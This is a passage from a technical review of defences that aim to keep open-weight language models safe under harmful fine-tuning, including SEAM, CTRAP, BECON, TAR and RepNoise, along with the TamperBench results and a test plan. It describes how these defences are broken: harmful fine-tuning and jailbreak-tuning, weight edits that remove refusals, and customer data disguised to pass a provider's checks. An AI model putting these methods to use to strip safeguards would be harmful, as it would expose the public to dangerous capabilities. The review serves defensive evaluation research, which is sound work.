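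$H$ is the table, known as the Hessian. Even with this shortcut, the cosine term roughly tripled the training time.

Llama-2-7B was trained for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, GPT-4o's refusals of the same questions, and 4,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. It was then attacked by fine-tuning on 1,000 other harmful examples. A classifier scored its answers for harmfulness, and its average score on four standard benchmarks measured general ability.

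| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, unprotected | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

The model still refused harmful requests after a weak fine-tuning attack, but produced strings of "to", "the" and "a" after a strong one. Training a model damaged this way on 10,000 further examples for 50 epochs hardly improved its ability.

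Before any attack, SEAM lowered the average ability score only from 51.6% to 50.8%. Benign fine-tuning worked about as well as before on three tasks and slightly worse on school mathematics, where accuracy was 17.3% instead of 18.8%. The drop was larger on newer models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 61.5% to 55.2%.

SEAM might leave the software firm's model usable despite the contaminated support tickets. When Wang and colleagues mixed 20% harmful examples into ordinary data, the protected model kept its general ability and its harmfulness rose only to 9.5%, compared with 76.6% without SEAM. The benign examples probably pull the weights back before the damage builds up.

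Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% and general ability stays above 30%. None of their main attacks on Llama-2-7B met both conditions, but three other runs did. One was on Llama-3.2-3B (17.5% harmfulness, 40.4% ability) and another on Llama-3.1-8B (12.6% and 35.5%). In the third, they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked with the other seven. The gentlest attack reached 11.7% harmfulness with ability almost intact.

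SEAM also barely protects against an attacker who removes refusals by editing the weights directly. This attack succeeded 98% of the time on the SEAM model and 99% on the unprotected model, because it involves no harmful training to trigger the collapse. Further training on varied refusals cut the success rate to 36%. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could teach the model one specific harmful task while preserving its general ability, and they have not tested very large models.

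In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) also aim to make the model collapse. They argue that selective unlearning can't work on a capable model, because an attacker can quickly redirect its general abilities to the harmful task. They conclude that a defence must remove those abilities too, but only if someone trains the model to be harmful.

During safety training, CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and asks the resulting model to predict the same fixed token $e$ whatever it reads. In outline:

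$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{harm}(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{collapse}} = -\sum_j \log P(e \mid x_{<j};\, \theta')$$

CTRAP applies its loss to $\theta'$, the weights after a simulated harmful fine-tuning step, so the released model can still write normally. If someone continues harmful fine-tuning, the model's language ability should gradually decay. Yi and colleagues say that benign fine-tuning does not trigger this decay. The developer needs harmful examples for the simulated step and at least one extra gradient calculation per update. TAR also simulates attacks, but it trains the model to remain safe after them, whereas CTRAP trains it to lose its language ability.

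### Shaping the curvature of the loss

Gradient descent is slow in a long, narrow valley. The steep sides force the trainer to take short steps, and the floor slopes so gently that short steps make little progress. The condition number $\kappa$ measures how narrow the valley is, as the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For a bowl-shaped loss with a suitable learning rate, a standard result says that

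$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2$$

A hundred steps reduce the right-hand side to 0.003% of its starting value if $\kappa$ is 10, but only to 99% if $\kappa$ is 10,000. Zheng, Bai and colleagues used this effect in *Model immunization from a condition number perspective* (2025), raising the condition number of the harmful loss in linear models and image networks.

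Nguyen and colleagues point out that the result gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, and training can be much faster than the limit allows. Take the loss

$$L = \tfrac12\,(100x^2 + 0.01y^2)$$

with both parameters at 1. The condition number is 10,000 and the loss is 50.005. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 takes $x$ to zero and leaves $y$ at 0.9999. The loss is then 0.005, so a single step has removed 99.99% of it. The step in $x$ is so effective because the loss is steep at the starting point.

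They therefore try to put the released model on a plateau, where the harmful loss is high but almost flat. A security vector also makes harmful gradients small, but it does so by making the harmful loss low. Their method, BECON, minimises

$$L_{\text{refuse}} + \lambda_1\big[L_{harm}(\theta) - L_{harm}(\theta - \rho\,\hat g)\big] + \lambda_2 \min_k \|g_k\|^2 - \lambda_3 \max_k \|g_k\|^2$$

The first term keeps the model refusing. In the second, $\hat g$ is the direction of the harmful gradient, and the bracket measures how much an attacker's step of length $\rho$ would lower the harmful loss. If the loss would fall from 5.0 to 4.6, the bracket is 0.4, and training minimises this value. The last two terms raise the condition number without computing the Hessian. Training splits each harmful batch into small groups, calculates a gradient $g_k$ for each, and makes the smallest gradient smaller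 and the largest one larger.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples of school mathematics, 20% of which they had replaced with harmful ones:

| Preparation before fine-tuning | Harmful answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 23.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues' method, adapted | 27.8% |
| Refusal training with curvature terms | 20.1% |
| Refusal training with plateau term | 10.4% |
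| BECON | 3.7% |

The plateau term provided most of the protection here. On two other datasets, however, the curvature terms alone provided all or nearly all of it. The two effects are hard to separate because one of the curvature terms also shrinks some harmful gradients.

BECON also slowed relearning after NPO. After relearning on 60 samples, a model treated with NPO alone rose from 26% to 63% on WMDP's biology questions, but one treated with both methods reached only 36%.

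BECON's protection weakened with further training when an attacker had full control and used only harmful data. The share of harmful answers rose from 1% after five passes over the data to 3.4% after ten, 27.5% after twenty and 50.2% after fifty. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. Booster, an older method that uses almost the same plateau term but no curvature terms, stayed within about three percentage points of BECON at every stage.

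BECON's effects on ordinary use were mixed. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%, while accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 38.9% to 42.5%. Benign fine-tuning worked better than before on news articles and slightly worse on mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset. Attackers usually train on small batches with an optimiser such as AdamW, which enlarges small gradients and so may partly cancel the benefit of a plateau.

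### Spectral deformation and its limit

Rosati and colleagues raise the curvature much more directly. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 2. Their method, spectral deformation, replaces that layer with two layers that multiply by 20,000 and by 0.0001. The output is the same, but if a training step adds 0.001 to the second number, the combined factor jumps from 2 to 22. Any learning rate large enough to teach the model something therefore also ruins the model's performance.

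In a real model, they apply this to the 25 largest singular values of a few weight matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. The procedure needs no harmful data. It took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model and changed benchmark results by at most about one point. With a multiplier of 10,000, Llama-3.1-8B broke down in every attempt to restore its knowledge of biological threats. The same result on general harmful data required a multiplier of a million.

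The method doesn't distinguish harmful training from any other kind, so a bank fine-tuning such a model on its own letters would also wreck it. Small multipliers can also make harmful training faster, because they enlarge the gradients without making the model unstable.

Rosati and colleagues recommend the method for preventing accidental misuse, not for stopping determined attackers. They prove that someone with enough knowledge can restore fast training by accepting a larger model, and that the same limit applies to a broad class of defences that slow convergence. They conclude that stronger protection would have to rely on something other than slowing convergence.

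### Data and computing costs

Nguyen and colleagues measured the time and memory that several methods need to immunise Llama-2-7B on a single graphics processor.

| Method | Data the developer needs | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | refusals of harmful requests | – | – |
| RepNoise | harmful answers, benign text | 2.6 hours | 87 GB |
| TAR | harmful data for simulated attacks, benign text | 2.7 hours | 78 GB |
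| SEAM | harmful answers, refusals, benign examples | – | – |
| CTRAP | harmful examples for the simulated step | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues' method, adapted | harmful examples | 1.5 hours | 80 GB |
| BECON | about 5,000 harmful answers, refusals | 5.7 hours | 60 GB |
| Spectral deformation | none | – | – |

A few hours on one processor is a trivial one-time expense for a company that has just trained a large model. Choosing the harmful data is harder, because the developer has to guess what other people will want to teach the model. Some protection carries over to new data. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the harmful examples in a customer's data with ones from a different collection, BECON still cut harmful answers from 15.8% to 2.7% on one task. They expect BECON to work less well when the harm differs substantially from the examples used for immunisation.

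## Testing whether a defence survives fine-tuning

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues attacked TAR with 28 fine-tuning set-ups and reported that it withstood up to 5,000 training steps. Rosati and colleagues reported that a model treated with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests with small changes and found that neither claim held.

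### Two claims that failed on retesting

Qi and colleagues tested the defended models that the two teams had released, at first using the teams' own code. The RepNoise test always used the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five attacks left the defended model almost as harmful as undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

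TAR was tested on WMDP's multiple-choice questions about biological threats. Before any attack, the defended model got about 25% right, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from the original paper, which had reported that two had no effect and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. They ran each attack five times, and each exceeded 60% at least once, close to the undefended model's score. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the original results were genuine, but an attacker would keep the run with the highest accuracy.

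Replacing the teams' training programs with a widely used one made attacks on both defences more reliable. Changing the learning-rate schedule also made attacks on TAR more reliable. Qi and colleagues found that the first few steps of fine-tuning produced very large gradients in the TAR model, which they suspect broke the model before it could relearn anything. If so, TAR depended on unstable training and failed when training began smoothly.

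Fine-tuning on harmless data also undid much of both defences. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. With TAR, fine-tuning on text its developers had meant the model to retain restored much of its accuracy on questions about biological threats. That text wasn't supposed to contain the missing knowledge, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

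The format of the questions also affected the score. An early release of TAR scored about 25% when Qi and colleagues used WMDP's standard format, but more than 45% when they put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or people read the answers. Some biology texts had been included by mistake in the data that the model was meant to remember, so TAR's developers released a corrected version. The new version didn't have this weakness, but it often gave nonsensical answers to questions such as "What is microbiology?" It solved 4.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, with a rate of 18.8% on one benchmark, up from 4.3%.

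The original paper's main table also hid a weakness by averaging the results over all 28 attacks. Only two of these used LoRA adapters, and those two largely broke the defence even in the developers' own tests. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 26% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be 28%, barely above guessing, although an attacker would have two ways to succeed.

Other defences have done similarly badly in outside tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred training steps. Some of this gap may come from the different units, since training on 10,000 examples in batches of 32 takes only 313 steps. But TAR's developers claimed resistance to thousands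 of steps, and the attacks that broke it took 1,000.

### A test plan

These failures suggest a plan for anyone who has to judge a claim of robustness:

1. State who controls the training and what they can change. A safe with a TL-15 rating should resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a claim about a model can be just as specific.
2. Search over the settings. Vary the learning rate, its schedule and the number of steps, and try both full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters.
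3. Run each attack with several random seeds.
4. Vary the data. Include kinds of harm that the developer didn't use in building the defence, mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples, and purely benign data.
5. Measure general ability before the attack, to see what the defence costs, and again afterwards, to see whether the attacker has a useful model.
6. Use more than one safety benchmark and more than one prompt format, and read some of the answers.
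7. Ask someone who understands the defence to design an attack on it.
8. Attack an undefended copy of the same model with the same effort.
9. Report the worst case and the number of attempts it took, alongside any average.

A test that uses few random seeds can miss an attack that works. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, a tester who runs it once will miss it 80% of the time. A tester who runs it five times will still miss it 33% of the time, and needs 14 runs to bring the risk below 5%. The attacker needs five runs on average to succeed once, and can discard the failures.

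Evaluators need to measure the model's ability after the attack, because a ruined model can still score as harmful. It no longer refuses, and a judge model may rate its answers as compliant even if they are useless. Without this check, a defence like SEAM, which is meant to ruin the model when it is attacked, could appear to have failed when it had worked.

The first step of the plan also limits what we can conclude from a good result. Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks from other phases of the fine-tuning process and found that they rarely worked. A defence that passes every test of harmful fine-tuning may therefore give no protection against a poisoned adapter.

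Few developers publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against fine-tuning attacks before release.

### TamperBench

The largest test of this kind is TamperBench, a benchmark and software toolkit that appeared in February 2026. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), the extended version of a paper for the KDD conference in August, describes attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

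They used nine classes of tampering:

- Two consisted of fine-tuning on openly harmful data, with and without LoRA.
- One used harmful data in French.
- Three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful examples combined with a phrasing that gets round refusals.
- Two used only benign data, with and without LoRA.
- One altered the model's internal representations during use and left the weights alone.

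For each model and attack, a search program made 40 attempts with different settings, varying the learning rate over a thousandfold range and the number of training steps from 16 to 1,024. The exception was the attack on internal representations, which Hossain and colleagues ran with one fixed configuration because it needed seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack.

Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attempt counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 10% of its starting value, so a model that began at 45% had to keep at least 40.5%. They reported the most harmful of the attempts that met this condition. When they dropped the condition, the most harmful version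 of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

Every model, including the defended ones, had a worst score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84 across all of them. Full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. Benign fine-tuning did less damage but still made models more harmful.

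Some apparent resistance was only a lack of ability. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8B model 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing. Larger models were no safer in a shorter series of tests, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93.

Choosing the highest of 40 scores slightly overstates harmfulness, because high scores are sometimes partly luck. The comparison between defended and undefended models is still fair, because both went through the same search.

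### Results for individual defences

Three of the five defences tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave no real protection: ReFAT, LAT and Representation Routing (also called circuit breaking). A fourth, CRL, trains the model to represent harmful prompts so similarly that it can't answer them in detail. CRL lowered the average score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it.

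TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but it reduced the MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Part of the loss came from answers that didn't give the letter the test asked for, but the score was still only 24% when a judge model read the answers. The drop also made the attacker's task easier, because an attacker who starts with a model at 18% only has to keep it at 16.2% or above, and guessing among ten options gets about 10%.

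The choice of judge also affects TAR's result. With a second scoring model, TAR's average score after malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, which makes the defence look much stronger. A summary of the February version, on FAR.AI's page for *Stephen Casper*, instead names CRL, then called Triplet, as the strongest defence.

Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, producing another 21 defended models. They attacked these models in the same way. The scores in the table are averages over the malicious attacks.

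| Defence | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | limits how much one harmful training step would help an attacker | within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| CRL | makes harmful prompts look alike inside the model | same as Booster |
| RSN-Tune | trains only neurons linked to safety | same as Booster |
| SDD | trains fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful prompts | same as Booster |
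| CTRL | rewrites training data into more predictable text | 0.70 or higher; MMLU-Pro fell from 38–46% to 7–9% on the Llama models |
| T-Vaccine | applies Vaccine to selected layers | same as CTRL |
| TAR | simulates attacks during training | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; no effect on the other two |

Some of these failures may come from the set-up. Most defences ran with the settings from their original papers, which their developers had chosen for other models and weaker attacks. The damage seen with CTRL also appeared when Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data mixture without CTRL's rewriting. RSN-Tune showed no benefit in their checks, but its original code showed none either.

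To make the test fairer, they therefore tuned Booster and a variant of TAR against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. Booster then reduced the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The TAR variant reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every score was 0.82 or higher, with or without this tuning.

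The weaker attack resembles the situation of the software firm, whose data contains about 3% abusive tickets. So a defence that fails against someone who downloads the weights could still help the firm when contamination is light.

TamperBench covers only defences based on refusal, so its results aren't evidence against filtering the pretraining data. It also doesn't include RepNoise, SEAM, CTRAP or BECON.

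### Failures that fine-tuning tests miss

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that models defended with TAR and SEAM refuse harmful requests but retain harmful knowledge, which an attacker can extract without fine-tuning. In hosted fine-tuning, a customer can disguise harmful training data so that the provider's checks don't detect it.

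The first failure means that tests of open-weight models have to cover more than fine-tuning, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also points out. Because of the second, a clean result from a provider's data filter isn't evidence that the customer's model is safe. The provider has to test the finished model too, and even that test may miss a hidden trigger.

### Applying the plan to security vectors

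TamperBench doesn't include security vectors, which can't protect open weights anyway. Security vectors are worth testing when an honest trainer has contaminated data or when a provider hosts fine-tuning. In both cases, the tester should examine the backbone model after removing the vector.

| Test | Evidence so far | Result that would count against security vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rates | Zhou and colleagues tried several; Rosati and colleagues tried three, without the min-min stage | the complete method also fails at rates that trainers normally use |
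| More steps | Zhou and colleagues varied the number of epochs; Rosati and colleagues used up to 10,000 harmful examples | harmful answers return within a run of ordinary length |
| Several random seeds | Zhou and colleagues give one figure per setting | one run in five loses its protection |
| Unfamiliar kinds of harm | one mismatch between two datasets, which weakened protection | a vector built from varied data fails on a kind of harm that it doesn't cover |
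| Data chosen to get round the vector | none | a hostile customer needs hardly more examples than without the vector |
| Benign fine-tuning | invented profiles and LIMA | the backbone complies more often than after ordinary fine-tuning |
| General ability and the new task | MT-Bench, MMLU, memorised profiles | the model learns new skills much less well than after filtering the data |
| More than one safety measure | three prompt sets and one judge; a different classifier in Rosati and colleagues' test | a second judge finds many harmful answers that the first missed |
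| Hidden triggers | none | an ordinary system prompt brings out the harmful behaviour |
| Relearning after removal | none | the backbone learns the harm much faster than one that never trained on it |

The learning-rate test is the most urgent because protection disappeared when Rosati and colleagues ran it. Repeating their test with the complete method and several seeds would show whether the min-min stage prevents this. If protection still disappeared, the claim for security vectors would have to be limited to low learning rates.

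For the relearning test, the tester would fine-tune one model on the full data with the security vector on, and a second model on the same data without the harmful examples. The tester would then briefly train both on harmful examples with no vector, to see whether the first model learns the harmful behaviour faster.

The software firm doesn't need to run every test in the table, but it should decide what counts as failure before it sees any results. Suppose its original model gives abusive replies to 2% of 300 test messages. A rise to 5% after fine-tuning would be about twice the standard error, roughly the smallest change that one run can separate from chance. The firm could train with five seeds at its planned learning rate and five more at double that rate, and reject the vector if any run reached 5%. It should then retest the worst model on new messages, since the highest of ten scores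 may be partly due to chance.

### Measuring the attacker's costs

Defenders reply that a safeguard can be useful even if some attack eventually breaks it. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may still make attacks harder in some cases. Casper and colleagues go further, saying that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the work burdensome.

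Needing extra training steps may not hinder an attacker much. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also note that results are hard to compare because researchers measure attacks in different ways, such as tokens, steps, compute or effort.

A better measure is the total cost of getting a model that is both harmful and useful. If one run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost is

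$$C = C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{labour}} + \frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose an attack on an undefended model costs $20 in computing and always works. A defence that makes the attack take ten times as long and succeed in only one run out of five raises the average computing cost of a successful attack to $200/0.2 = $1,000. That is fifty times as much, but most people who would want such a model could still afford it. The defence would be a much greater obstacle if the attacker also had to hire a specialist for a month or assemble a dataset that isn't available anywhere. A developer who claims that a defence raises costs should therefore report the computing cost, specialist labour and data needed to attack the defended and the undefended model, using the cheapest known attack.

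Once one person removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and publishes the result, anyone can download it for free. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that people have fine-tuned to lack safeguards. A defence for open-weight models therefore has to be too expensive to remove even for the most capable person willing to share the result. It also achieves little if a similar model without the defence is available, because the attacker can use that one instead.

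In hosted fine-tuning, the provider keeps the weights, so each hostile customer has to break the defence from scratch. Failed attempts also leave records that the provider can investigate. A security vector that forced such a customer to make fifty attempts instead of one could therefore be useful, even if the fiftieth worked.
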